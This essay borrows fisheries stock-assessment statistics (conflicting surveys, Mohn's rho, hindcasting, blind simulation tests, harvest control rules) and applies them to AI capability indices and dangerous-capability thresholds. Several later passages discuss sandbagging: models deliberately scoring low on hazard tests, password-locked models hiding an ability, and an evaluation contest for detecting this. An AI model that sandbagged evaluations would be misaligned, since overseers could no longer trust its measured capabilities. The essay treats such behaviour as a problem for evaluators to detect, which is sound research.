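Suppose one survey implies a stock of 100,000 tonnes and another implies 200,000, each with a standard error of 10%. A standard fit that weights them equally gives an estimate of 141,000 tonnes, with a 95% interval from 123,000 to 162,000. The first survey's interval ends at 122,000 and the second's begins at 164,000, so the combined interval lies in the gap between them. It is also narrower than either survey's interval in percentage terms. If one survey is right and the other is badly off, the combined estimate is wrong whichever survey is right.

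*Analysis of Contradictory Data Sources in Fish Stock Assessment* (Schnute and Hilborn, 1993) develops a likelihood that allows for a data source or the model being wrong, with northern cod as the example. When the data are contradictory, the most likely value under this likelihood falls at one of the extremes, and the uncertainty is larger.

The cod assessments show how hard it is to know which source to drop. Government scientists did not always take a midpoint between the survey and the catch rate. *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance* (Murphy and Shelton, 1997) reports that in 1988 they fitted both sources together, and the survey got about seven times the weight because only the survey data were split by age. In hindsight, neither source was reliable throughout. A scientist who had learned from the misleading 1986 survey to trust the catch rate would have been badly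 misled again from 1988 to 1990.

Francis recommends fitting one model with the doubtful source and another without it, then telling managers that either could be right. Giving the source less weight instead produces an answer between the two and hides the disagreement. He suggests the same approach for uncertain catch records, with one version using the best estimate and two others using catches 30% higher and 30% lower. With many sources, though, there can be too many versions to manage. A 2009 assessment of bocaccio, a Pacific rockfish, had ten abundance indices.

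Before building alternatives, the analyst should look for a mistaken assumption. *The Law of Conflicting Data* (Maunder and Piner, 2017) holds that if data conflict more than sampling error can explain, the model is misspecified, and changing the weights may not fix it. In the cod assessments, the mistaken assumption was probably that both indices were proportional to the stock. Francis agrees that the analyst should try to fix the model first, but notes that finding a conflict is much easier than finding its cause.

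### Questions that come in groups

Many AI tests ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without allowing for such groups. The last column below converts his results into effective numbers of questions by dividing the actual number by the square of the ratio of the standard error with grouping to the one without.

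| Test | Questions | Groups | Ratio of standard errors | Effective questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| RACE-H, reading | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,900 |
| MGSM, mathematics in ten languages | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides about a third as much information. Repeating each question helps only up to a point, because it averages out the randomness in a model's answers but not the luck of which questions are on the test. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the score, and further repetition can remove at most two-thirds of the original variance.

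His correction requires knowing which questions belong together. For cases where nobody has recorded this, *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) proposes grouping prompts by the similarity of their text, and tries this on four sets of prompts that probe models for security weaknesses. Similar wording is an imperfect guide, since two differently worded questions can depend on the same fact.

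### Benchmarks that repeat each other

Whole benchmarks also overlap. They may take questions from the same sources, use the same format, or rely on the same AI model to grade answers. *BenchScope* (2026) calculated that six benchmarks on a public leaderboard carry only about 1.7 independent signals across 4,576 models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) could choose only 12 of 54 benchmarks before every remaining one had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one already chosen.

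These figures are not a reason to discard the other benchmarks. Benchmarks agree partly because some models really are better than others, just as two good thermometers agree almost perfectly as the weather changes. Averaging the thermometers' readings still reduces their separate errors. A benchmark of pure noise would correlate with nothing and so look highly independent. The weights should depend on whether benchmarks err in the same direction after the analyst has allowed for each model's general capability, which neither count measures.

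Where the misses are correlated, repetition gives some skills extra weight. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) makes this point about simple averages, and it also applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty effectively doubles its weight in the fit, even though it adds no questions. If one benchmark measures a model's capability to within 4 points, and each half has the same noise level as the whole, the fit treats the halves as independent readings and reports an error of 2.8 points.

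Ho and colleagues suggest fitting individual questions instead, where the data exist. Splitting a benchmark would then not affect the fit, but MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with about 16,000 questions, would far outweigh a test with 100. Dividing each benchmark's question count by its design effect can correct this. If wrong answers to questions from the same benchmark have a correlation of 0.01, MMLU counts as about 99 independent questions and the small test as about 50.

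Epoch AI estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, which reduces the influence of erratic benchmarks but doesn't correct for errors that benchmarks share. Suppose an index contains ten coding benchmarks and one hacking test. The coding benchmarks largely determine the capability estimates, so their scores fit well and they get low noise levels. The hacking test fits poorly and gets a high noise level, even if its results are accurate. Francis warns of the same problem in stock assessment, where a model that estimates its own weights can give a survey less weight because it fits the survey poorly. The risk is greatest for a test that few models have taken, because one surprising score has more effect on its estimated noise level.

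### Twenty general benchmarks against one hazard test

Suppose that 20 general benchmarks put a model at 150 on the ECI, and each fixes its capability to within 4 points. A hacking test with a difficulty of 155, a slope of 0.1 and a noise level of 0.1 gives the model 77%, which corresponds to a capability of 167, with an error of 4.8 points. If one number must explain everything, each result counts in proportion to one divided by its squared error:

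general benchmarks: 20 / 4² = 1.25

hacking test: 1 / 4.8² = 0.04

The hacking test gets about 3% of the weight and raises the estimate from 150 to 150.6. A model at that level should score 39% on the test, but this one scored almost four standard deviations higher. If the program raised the test's noise level from 0.1 to 0.3, the gap would shrink to 1.3 standard deviations, which is not unusual, and the test would lose eight-ninths of its influence.

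Allowing for correlation helps a little. If the errors of the 20 general benchmarks have a correlation of 0.3, the benchmarks count as three independent ones, and the estimate rises to 153. The larger problem is the assumption that general capability and hacking ability are the same thing.

A hierarchical model relaxes this assumption by treating hacking ability as general capability plus a deviation, and it estimates the typical size of that deviation from other AI models. The third row below uses an assumed standard deviation of 8 points for this deviation.

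| Treatment | Estimated hacking ability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One number, independent errors | 150.6 | 149–152 |
| One number, correlated errors | 153 | 149–157 |
| Separate hacking ability | 163 | 155–171 |
| Hacking test alone | 167 | 158–176 |

The first interval is the narrowest and excludes every value that the hacking test makes plausible. The third result depends heavily on the size of the usual deviation. With a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 8, the estimate would be 153.

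### Separate scores, hierarchical models and two fits

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and hacking. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with a general score of 160 should. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have scored higher on software engineering than on the general index. But Epoch AI scales every domain to the level of the general index, so the scores can't show whether hacking is advancing faster than other skills. An index for a single field also uses less data, and Epoch AI accepts as few as two benchmarks. Letting a program find the dimensions is even riskier, as the two competing solutions in *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* showed.

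Evaluators already use hierarchical models within tests. The UK's AI Security Institute built one called HiBayES. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes its use in a joint exercise in which British, European and Australian testers ran two open models ten times on each hacking task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) carries uncertainty from single attempts to tasks to whole scenarios, and warns that averaging at each level can hide how a model performs in a particular field.

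Hierarchical models pull results based on little data towards the average. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) presents this as an advantage because it steadies the scores of tasks with few questions. Suppose a model averages 40% across tasks, and the spread between tasks gives this average the weight of 20 questions. If the model gets nine of ten questions right on one task, its estimate for that task is (9 + 8) / (10 + 20), or 57%. If it gets 180 of 200 right, the estimate is 85%. On a short hazard test, the pull towards the average makes an alarming result look milder, so evaluators should publish the raw score as well.

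Francis's first rule suggests giving priority to the hazard test, since it measures the ability in question most directly. This works better for high scores than for low ones, which can result from poor elicitation or sandbagging. But a high score can also mislead if the model saw the answers in training or found a way to cheat. Evaluators who can't rule this out could follow his advice on doubtful surveys and report two fits. In the example, the fit that includes the hacking test gives a hacking ability of 163. Leaving the test out gives 150, with an interval from 134 to 166 to allow for the usual deviation. A second hacking test, with new questions and a different grader, would help evaluators choose between the fits more than another 20 general benchmarks would.

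## Checking an estimate when the truth is never seen

Nobody can compare an estimate of a fish stock with the real number of fish, so fisheries scientists use partial checks. They compare old estimates with newer ones for the same year, test whether a model can predict data it hasn't used, and try their methods on simulated populations whose size they know.

### Refitting the model without recent years

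In a retrospective analysis, the analyst deletes the latest year of data, refits the same model, and records the stock estimate for the last remaining year. The analyst then deletes another year and repeats this, often about five times. Each result is the estimate managers would have received from the model at the time.

Mohn's rho, named after the fisheries scientist Robert Mohn, summarises how far these results differ from the estimates for the same years based on all the data:

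*ρ* = the average of (*B*ₛ − *B*ₐ) / *B*ₐ

where *B*ₛ is the estimate from the shortened data and *B*ₐ the one from all the data. In this invented example, biomass is in thousands of tonnes:

| Last year of shortened data | Estimate for that year then | Estimate from all the data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 150 | 120 | +25% |
| 2021 | 132 | 110 | +20% |
| 2022 | 130 | 100 | +30% |
| 2023 | 108 | 90 | +20% |
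| 2024 | 84 | 80 | +5% |

The differences average 20%, so *ρ* is 0.20. Suppose the full data run to 2025 and the model estimates that year's stock at 84,000 tonnes, a slight recovery from 80,000. Dividing by 1.2 to correct for the usual overestimate gives 70,000, so the decline has probably continued. The correction assumes the newest estimate is as far off as the earlier ones were. Only one year of data has been added since the 2024 estimate, so its 5% difference may still grow.

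A consistent pattern usually means that something the model treats as constant is changing. If a survey crew gets steadily better at catching fish, a model that assumes constant catchability will attribute the larger catches to a larger stock. Over the following years, the cohorts in those surveys will yield fewer fish than the model predicted, and its estimates for them will fall. By then, the model will have overestimated the next few cohorts for the same reason.

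A model can have a *ρ* of zero and still be wrong, because a model that gave new data no weight would never revise its estimates. In *Empirical validation of integrated stock assessment models to ensuring risk equivalence*, Kell, Mosqueira and colleagues (2024) warn that analysts can remove retrospective patterns by ignoring data. Analysts can also make a model fit its past data better by adding more parameters than the data justify.

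### Predicting data the model has not used

Kell and colleagues therefore recommend hindcasting. The analyst again removes the latest years of data, but then uses the model to predict the removed observations, such as survey readings or catch rates. These predictions can be checked because the observations, unlike the size of the stock, are known.

The prediction needs a standard of comparison. The mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, divides the model's average error by that of a naive forecast, which assumes that each observation will equal the one before. Suppose an index stood at 100 in the last year the model used:

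| Year | Observed | Model's prediction | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 102 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| 3 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 80 | 94 | 100 |

The model is off by 10.5 on average and the naive forecast, which repeats the last reading, is off by 15, so the MASE is 0.7. A value above 1 would mean that the model predicted worse than the naive forecast.

Kell and colleagues used albacore tuna in the Indian Ocean as their example. The commission that manages the stock had built 1,440 versions of its assessment, covering every combination of several assumptions about natural mortality, steepness, selectivity and other matters. The data contained too little information to choose between many of these assumptions. Analysts can use predictive skill, rather than their preference for a particular answer, to reject or down-weight some versions.

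Hindcasting tests a model's predictions of the data, however, not its estimate of the stock. If one version of a model has twice as many fish as another but half the catchability, both predict the same catch rates. For the albacore, Kell and colleagues mainly had to predict the catch rates of fishing fleets, because few other data exist for the high seas. A model of northern cod could have predicted the fleet's catch rates well while missing the stock's decline.

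### Inventing a population

In a simulation test, scientists check estimates against a fish population they have invented. *ss3sim* (Anderson, Monnahan and colleagues, 2013) describes software that does this with Stock Synthesis. The user sets up an "operating model", which generates a population with known numbers, deaths and recruits. The software then draws catches, surveys and age samples from this population, with random errors, and gives only these data to a separate "estimation model". It compares the resulting estimates with the true values, then repeats the process with new random errors.

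Their demonstration used a cod-like stock and 100 repetitions of each set-up. Estimates of spawning biomass were better when the estimation model was given the correct natural mortality than when it had to estimate it. A noisier survey made the estimates worse, mostly in recent years.

If both models use the same equations, such a test shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold. Anderson and colleagues recommend starting with this kind of test, using small errors, to find mistakes in the code. In a harder test, the population has features that the estimation model leaves out.

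### The blind test of 1996

The National Research Council's *Improving Fish Stock Assessments* (1998) reports a hard test of this kind, in which scientists who regularly assessed real stocks assessed five invented ones. Their methods ranged from a simple model without ages to one with about 400 parameters. The scientists had 30 years of catches, age samples, surveys and catch rates. They knew how the fish grew and how often age readers made mistakes, but not natural mortality, catchability, selectivity or how much catch went unreported.

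Zheng and Quinn (1998), in *Description of Age-Structured Simulation Model*, set out how they built the populations. The basic equations were the usual ones, including the Baranov catch equation and Beverton–Holt recruitment, but several common assumptions were false:

- Natural mortality changed at random each year, between 0.18 and 0.27.
- By the last year, boats were 50% better at catching fish than in the first year, even with the same number of fish in the sea. Their catchability also rose as the stock shrank.
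- The survey had a domed selectivity curve. It caught three-year-olds and 15-year-olds only half as well as seven-year-olds.

The table below gives the errors in final-year biomass for one of the simpler versions of Stock Synthesis.

| Stock | Further complication | Error using the survey | Error using catch rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, declining | Fleet shifts to younger fish | −20% | +230% |
| 2, declining | The same, and 30% of the catch unreported | −31% | +359% |
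| 3, declining | As stock 1, and survey catchability doubles halfway | +46% | +461% |
| 4, declining | None | −2% | +35% |
| 5, recovering | None | −31% | −41% |

The committee had told the analysts that a new survey vessel took over halfway through, so they could estimate a separate catchability for each vessel. The error for stock 3 was 46% with separate estimates and 78% without them. The committee doubted that anyone would have found the change from the data alone.

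Some methods did far worse. One spreadsheet model had an average error of almost 1,800% when it used only catch rates. More complex models, which let catchability or selectivity change, performed better with bad data, but none did well on every stock.

After the first round, the committee revealed the true average natural mortality, 0.225, but this helped less than one might expect. One analyst estimated it from the data for stock 1 and got 0.28, further from the truth than his original guess of 0.25. He had assumed a flat selectivity curve for the survey, so the model may have counted old fish as dead when the survey had only missed them.

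The models' estimates of how far a stock had declined were about as inaccurate as their estimates of how many fish were left, although the committee had also expected the decline estimates to be better. A method that gets the absolute scale wrong may therefore get the trend wrong too.

### What hindsight did and did not correct

The committee then ran a retrospective analysis, this time with the true values available. Three groups of analysts repeated their assessments with the first 15 years of data, the first 16, and so on up to 30. Of the 50 combinations of stock, method and choice of data, only eight had errors that averaged 25% or less in size over these 16 runs. One version of Stock Synthesis had an average error of 32% with survey data and 71% with catch rates.

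Errors tended to persist from one year to the next. The models were also slow to detect change, so they tended to overestimate shrinking stocks and underestimate growing ones. The National Research Council called this lag "disturbing" because managers most need an accurate estimate when a stock is falling.

Later data usually brought the early estimates closer together, but not always closer to the truth. For stock 4, the most complex model's estimates soon settled near the real numbers, even when it used only catch rates. For stock 3, they settled slowly and on the wrong values. An analyst who had only those estimates could have mistaken their growing agreement for accuracy.

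Luck may have affected the test's results, because the committee created each stock only once. The analysts also had less time and background information than usual. Their task was easier than normal in one respect, because the age samples were drawn at random from the whole catch or survey, whereas real samples are clustered by haul. The National Academies' *Findings and Recommendations*, the report's closing chapter, nonetheless concludes that small, realistic departures from standard assumptions can cause substantial errors.

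### Old assessments against new ones

For real stocks, the nearest equivalent is to compare published assessments with later ones. Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024) did this for 230 stocks and 986 assessments in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*. They compared each older assessment's biomass estimate for its final year with the newest assessment's estimate for the same year. Unlike in an ordinary retrospective analysis, scientists may have changed the model between assessments as well as added data.

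The main measure was depletion, the stock's biomass as a share of the highest in its history. The older assessments put this share 11.5% too high on average, with a standard error of 2.3%. They overestimated it for 152 stocks and underestimated it for 77. For 8.5% of assessments, the original figure was more than twice the newest one.

The errors were larger for overfished stocks, which Edgar and colleagues defined as those below 40% of their historical maximum. For these stocks, the overestimate was greatest in the final year of each assessment, the year that matters most for setting catch limits. This also distorts the trend. If a stock stays at 50,000 tonnes but the latest estimate is 60,000, managers see a recovery that hasn't happened, which Edgar and colleagues call a "phantom recovery". They estimate that correcting for such errors would raise the number of collapsed stocks, those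 below 10% of their maximum, from 13 to 24 of the 230.

Steven Cadrin, who has worked on stock assessments for decades, called the findings "invalid" in a news story that Saving Seafood (2024) excerpted. One of his reasons was that the newest assessment may be just as wrong as the older ones. The 1996 test supports him on this point, since the estimates for stock 3 settled on the wrong values. But if the errors were only random, they would roughly cancel out across 230 stocks, and an average shift of 11.5% is too large for that. Either the older assessments were too high or the newest ones are too low, and the comparison alone can't show which.

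Sorting the stocks by their newest estimates creates another problem. Suppose 100 stocks are all at 40% of their maximum, and every assessment has random errors. About half would fall below 40% in the newest assessment and count as overfished. Their older estimates would still average 40%, which is correct, but would look too optimistic beside the newest ones. The other half's older estimates would look too pessimistic. Edgar and colleagues found a similar contrast, with underestimates for healthy stocks. They got much the same results when they sorted stocks by their status five years earlier, but the problem remains if that status also came from the newest assessment. Sorting probably doesn't explain everything, because the 1996 test, in which the committee knew the truth, also found overestimates of declining stocks.

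### Do managers already correct for this?

Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, replied in the same news story that many managers already look back at past estimates and correct for a tendency to over- or undercount. They could do this by dividing the estimate by 1 + *ρ*, as in the example above. But Edgar and colleagues found no sign that the bias was smaller in recent assessments.

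In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary published with the study, Froese and Pauly (2024) ask why scientists had not corrected a strong bias they knew about. They blame models that overestimate how fast depleted stocks grow, and suggest returning to simpler models. The 1996 test offers little support for that remedy, since the simplest models, which ignored age, did worst. However, the committee had generated the test data with an age-structured model, which favoured methods of the same type. Froese and Pauly also recommend basing decisions on the lower end of the interval when there is strong doubt about a model.

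The dispute continued in 2025, when Froese and other colleagues argued in *Science* that ICES had recommended excessive catches in the western Baltic year after year. ICES published a reply in July. Zimmermann, Kraus and Kempf, of Germany's federal Thünen Institute, also defended ICES in *Has European fisheries management systematically failed?* (2025). They accept that stock models tend to be too optimistic when the environment changes quickly, but say that ICES has corrected for systematic deviations since 2020. They report that across 63 stocks, the predicted spawning biomass differed by an average of 3% from the figure "observed" in the following year.

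That figure measures something different from what Edgar and colleagues investigated. Nobody observes spawning biomass, so the forecast can only be compared with the next year's estimate. If two successive assessments both put a stock 30% too high because they assume the wrong natural mortality, the forecast will look accurate. One year also leaves little time for later assessments to correct the estimate. If ten successive assessments each lowered the estimate for the same year by 3%, the first estimate would end up 36% above the last.

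Zimmermann and colleagues also don't say whether overestimates and underestimates cancel in their average. If they do, one stock that is 30% too high and another that is 24% too low would average 3%. Single stocks can miss by more than 3%, as mackerel did when its 2026 estimate was about 15% above the highest forecast for that year. The 3% is evidence that ICES's forecasts are, on average, stable from one year to the next, but it can't show whether they are right.

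### Revising capability estimates

Anthropic's repeated refits of its capability index, the AECI, amount to a retrospective analysis. The September 2026 refit lowered the first estimates for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 by an average of 1.6 points. Mohn's rho would express this revision as a percentage, which is meaningless for an index with no natural zero, so the average revision in points is a better measure.

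Two models in one refit are too few to establish a pattern, particularly since the same new benchmarks affected both. Comparing Anthropic's unpublished refits for each past release date with today's estimates would provide more evidence. In such refits, the publication dates of the scores matter more than the release dates of the models, because a score added a year later would give the old estimate information that wasn't available at the time.

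Such a comparison would show whether claims of acceleration have the same weakness as phantom recoveries. Suppose each new model is at first overestimated by 1.6 points, and the latest came out two months after the previous record-holder, whose estimate has since been corrected. The overestimate alone would add almost 10 points a year to the slope between them.

Upward revisions matter more for safety than downward ones. The clearest case among released models is GPT-4 Turbo, whose score on the memory-flaw benchmark jumped solely because its supporting software improved.

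Cadrin's objection is weaker here, because a later success usually proves that the ability could be elicited. But we can't tell from the known cases how often first assessments are too low, because people hear about a revision only if someone goes back to an old model and gets better performance from it. To measure how often this happens, evaluators would have to choose old models at random and retest all of them.

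A method that detected trends as slowly as those in the 1996 test would underestimate AI capabilities, which have been growing. The line that Ho and colleagues fitted to data up to September 2024 underestimated them too.

### Invented benchmark scores

Ho and colleagues also tested the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by simulation. They invented AI models whose capabilities rose at a steady rate and then suddenly began to rise faster, along with benchmarks that grew steadily harder. They generated noisy scores from these and fitted the index to the scores alone. They then fitted two straight lines to the estimated capabilities of the best models, letting the program choose where one ended and the other began. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steep enough compared with the first.

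When the pace of improvement doubled for every model and noise was moderate, the method detected the change within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most, and raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

The method also gave many false alarms. When the invented pace never changed, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Suppose the chance of a real doubling is 20% and the method always detects one. The chance that an alarm reflects a real doubling is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38), or about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. In the real data, it found a 1.95-fold acceleration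 in spring 2024, just below their threshold of two.

This test was easier than the one in 1996. Each invented model had a single capability, as the index assumes, and Ho and colleagues varied the noise, the size of the acceleration and the share of models affected. A harder version could follow the fisheries committee more closely. Its organisers would invent models with separate general and hacking abilities, lower some scores to represent poor elicitation, and delete some of the results that a developer might want to hide. They could also make a few of the strongest models fail hazard tests on purpose. Several teams would then get only the remaining scores and try to estimate each model's hacking ability.

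With hundreds of repetitions, the organisers could check whether the teams' 95% intervals contained the true ability about 95% of the time. The result would depend on how the organisers imitated sandbagging and selective publication, and nobody knows enough about either to imitate it exactly. The test could still show whether a method works when either problem is present.

### Which prediction would count

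Hindcasting is easy to apply to AI, because evaluators can hide some scores and predict them from the rest. Ho and colleagues did something similar when they used the index to predict METR's time horizons and compared it with the simpler alternative of using a single benchmark. The index explained 85% of the variation, while GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. One mathematics benchmark reached 97%, but with only about ten models, which makes a close fit much easier to get.

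Predicting one benchmark score from others is weak evidence about danger, because the same poor prompts or refusals can lower all the scores. A method could predict them perfectly and still miss what a model can do, just as a fisheries model could accurately predict catch rates that are misleading about the size of the stock. Predicting a result that doesn't share those faults is more useful. The evaluator could state in advance how well the model will do when tested by a team with better tools or permission to train it. For biological risks, the evaluator could predict the outcome of a trial with novices, and for hacking, how often the model will break into real software with the owner's permission.

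The forecast should also be for a new model, since sudden jumps matter most. On the Firefox test, where Claude Opus 4.6 almost never succeeded and Mythos Preview scored 70.8%, a naive forecast would have missed by about 70 percentage points. A forecast of 30% would have missed by 41, giving a MASE of about 0.6 for that one prediction, which counts as skill by the fisheries standard. Yet a developer that had planned for 30% would have been unprepared. For dangerous capabilities, evaluators should report how often results exceed the top of the predicted interval, as well as the average error.

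Such records will build up slowly. Even if a method's 95% intervals contain the results for all ten of ten new models, the intervals may still be too narrow, because intervals that cover only 75% of results would do the same about once in 18 tries. Checking many tasks for each model adds less evidence than it seems to, because a breakthrough in hacking tends to raise all the hacking scores together.

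### Models with a known hidden ability

Password-locked models have a hidden ability that researchers can measure, unlike the size of a wild fish stock. Researchers could give a set of locked models to evaluators who don't have the passwords, and ask for an estimate and an interval for each model's full performance. They could then enter the passwords and measure how far off the estimates were.

The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging contest came close to this. Like the fisheries committee, its organisers prepared five cases and kept the answers from the analysts. But the analysts had to say which models were sandbagging, not estimate how well each one could perform.

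Performance with the password is only a minimum for the model's true ability, since better elicitation might raise it. An estimate well below that minimum is therefore wrong, but one above it may be right.

The number of locked models matters too. If a method's 95% intervals contained the measured performance of all 20 models tested, its real coverage could still plausibly be as low as 86%. Five models would provide very little evidence, and a method that worked on 20 models with the same kind of lock might still fail on a new kind. Since researchers make the locked models themselves, they can at least vary the type of lock, the locked ability and the strength of the model, and see which changes make the estimates worse.

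## Turning an uncertain estimate into a decision

Managers have to set a catch limit every year, however uncertain the stock estimate is. Many therefore agree in advance on a harvest control rule, a formula that converts the estimate into a permitted amount of fishing. Cope recommends doing this and using the rule to express how much risk managers will tolerate. AI developers have written policies with a similar purpose, but these mostly leave the level of accepted risk to judgement.

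### Targets, limits and the slope between them

A target reference point is a level that managers aim for, and a limit reference point is one they try never to cross. A stock may fluctuate around its target, but Kell and colleagues write that even a low probability of crossing a limit may call for immediate action. ICES's main target is *F*ₘₛᵧ, the fishing mortality that gives the largest catch the stock can sustain. Its main limit is *B*ₗᵢₘ, the spawning stock below which the stock is likely to produce fewer young.

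Winker, Cardinale and colleagues (2025), in *The ICES MSY approach to reference point estimation is not precautionary*, describe the ICES control rule. If the spawning stock, *B*, is above a trigger level, ICES advises fishing at *F*ₘₛᵧ. Below the trigger, the advised rate falls in proportion:

*F* = *F*ₘₛᵧ × *B* / *B*ₜᵣᵢggₑᵣ

For the four stocks in their study, the trigger was the limit plus a margin for error:

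*B*ₜᵣᵢggₑᵣ = *B*ₗᵢₘ × exp(1.645*σ*)

Here *σ* is the relative standard error of the latest stock estimate. The 1.645 appears because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre. A less certain estimate raises the trigger, so cuts begin earlier. The trigger is 39% above the limit for pollack around the British Isles, where *σ* is 0.2, and 67% above it for blackspot seabream off Portugal and Spain, where *σ* is about 0.31.

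According to Winker and colleagues, the yearly advice also sets fishing to zero if the stock is below its limit. But ICES advised a mackerel catch for 2026 even though it expected the stock to be below its limit that year, so the written rule doesn't fully describe the practice.

A sloping rule can magnify errors in the estimate. Suppose a rule allows boats to catch 20% of any stock above 100,000 tonnes, and a proportionally smaller percentage of a smaller stock. For a stock of 80,000 tonnes, the limit should be 16%, or 12,800 tonnes. If the assessment overestimates that stock by 20%, at 96,000 tonnes, the limit becomes 19.2% of the estimate, or about 18,400 tonnes. That is 44% more than the correct limit and 23% of the real stock, a higher percentage than the rule allows for a healthy one.

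### From a standard error to a smaller catch

US managers can build the margin directly into the catch. They start from the overfishing limit, the catch above which overfishing begins if the assessment is right, and reduce it:

catch limit = overfishing limit × exp(*zσ*)

In this formula, *σ* is the uncertainty in the logarithm of the overfishing limit, and *z* is the point on a standard bell curve where the area to the left equals the accepted chance of overfishing. If managers accept a 40% chance, *z* is −0.253. With a *σ* of 0.36, they multiply the overfishing limit by 0.91, a cut of about 9%. With a *σ* of 1, the cut is 22%.

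| Accepted chance of overfishing | Cut if *σ* is 0.36 | Cut if *σ* is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 9% | 22% |
| 30% | 17% | 41% |
| 5% | 45% | 81% |

The interval from a single assessment is usually too narrow to supply *σ*, because it doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong. Scientists on the US Pacific coast obtained the figure of 0.36 by measuring how much biomass estimates for the same stock and year differed between successive assessments. Their figure therefore includes the effect of changing the model or the analyst, but not any error that all the assessments share, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

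The 40% figure is the accepted chance of overfishing in a given year, while the 5% that ICES accepts is the chance of the stock falling below *B*ₗᵢₘ. A year of slight overfishing takes a stock a little way from its target, and managers can correct the catch the next year, but a stock below *B*ₗᵢₘ may produce too few young to recover quickly.

### Testing the rule on an invented fishery

The blind test of 1996 measured how wrong estimates of invented stocks can be. Management strategy evaluation also simulates what happens when managers act on such estimates. A program applies the control rule to each estimate, removes the resulting catch from the invented stock, and generates the next year's data from the remaining fish. It repeats this over decades of simulated time and across many random futures. Scientists then compare rules by how much catch they yield and how often the true stock falls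 below its limit.

This feedback can make up for a flawed assessment. If an overestimate leads to excessive catches, the stock shrinks, later surveys find fewer fish, and the rule lowers the catch. But the correction takes time. In the cycle that Winker and colleagues simulated, scientists assess the stock this year, using data up to last year, to set next year's catch. This delay can cause a rule that works in theory to fail in practice.

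The result also depends on which populations the scientists simulate. Kell and colleagues recommend a reference set that covers the most important plausible uncertainties, and a robustness set of less likely but more difficult cases. Doing well only when the simulated stock matches the assessment model is weak evidence that a rule works.

ICES has set most of its target fishing rates with EQSIM, a simpler program that leaves out the yearly cycle of assessment and forecast and can represent only one sex and one fleet. Winker and colleagues checked EQSIM's results for four stocks with a simulation that included the cycle, using 1,000 random futures for each rate they tried.

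| Stock | Rate from EQSIM | Rate from the fuller simulation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White anglerfish | 0.198 | 0.179 | −10% |
| Black-bellied anglerfish | 0.530 | 0.367 | −31% |
| Pollack | 0.337 | 0.288 | −15% |
| Blackspot seabream | 0.110 | 0.099 | −10% |

For the two anglerfish stocks and the pollack stock, fishing at the EQSIM rate led to a more than 5% chance of the stock being below its limit, which is the risk ICES had meant to avoid. The pollack result is the most useful for explaining why the two programs differ, because both represented that stock in the same way. EQSIM's simplified biology therefore can't explain the difference for pollack, and the remaining explanation is how EQSIM represents management.

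The simulations also showed that the fishery gains little by fishing close to the maximum. When Winker and colleagues lowered the rates to between about half and two-thirds of EQSIM's, long-term catches fell by only 4–5%, while spawning stocks grew by 20–80%. Because fishing somewhat too lightly reduces the catch only slightly, while fishing too heavily risks depleting the stock, they propose that ICES treat *F*ₘₛᵧ as an upper limit instead of a target.

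Crews would lose income at first, because a stock needs years to grow after fishing is cut, so Winker and colleagues suggest phasing in the lower rates. They tested only four stocks out of more than a hundred with comparable assessments, and simulated only one version of each. To save computing time, they added random error to the simulated stock's true size each year instead of refitting the assessment. Both the simulated stock and the size of that error came from the same assessment, so a mistake in it would affect both. If the assessments are too optimistic, even the lower rates may be too high.

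### An estimate of 150 and a threshold of 155

Suppose an AI developer requires stronger safeguards for any model above 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A new model has an estimated score of 150 with a standard error of 4, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is 150 + 1.645 × 4, or 156.6. A cautious developer would add the safeguards because this bound is above 155, even though the best estimate is five points below the threshold. The chance that the model's true score is above 155 is about 11%.

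This means acting whenever the estimate passes 148.4. The best score is rising by about 14 points a year, so the margin of 6.6 points would bring safeguards forward by five to six months. Halving the standard error would halve that period, which gives developers a reason to test more precisely, but also a reason to publish an interval that is too narrow. Someone outside the company should therefore check the interval.

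The margin should be wider the worse a missed crossing is compared with needless safeguards. If a missed crossing is *k* times as bad, the developer should act once the chance of a crossing exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). It can tolerate a 40% chance if a miss is 1.5 times as bad, but only a 5% chance if it is 19 times as bad. A developer that waits until the best estimate crosses the threshold is in effect treating the two errors as equally bad.

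This choice matters for Anthropic's AI research threshold, which is a twofold speed-up. METR's October 2026 estimate was close to that threshold, with an interval from 1.3 to 3. Someone who required proof of a crossing would look at the lower bound and conclude that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold, while someone who wanted to rule out a crossing would look at the upper bound and act.

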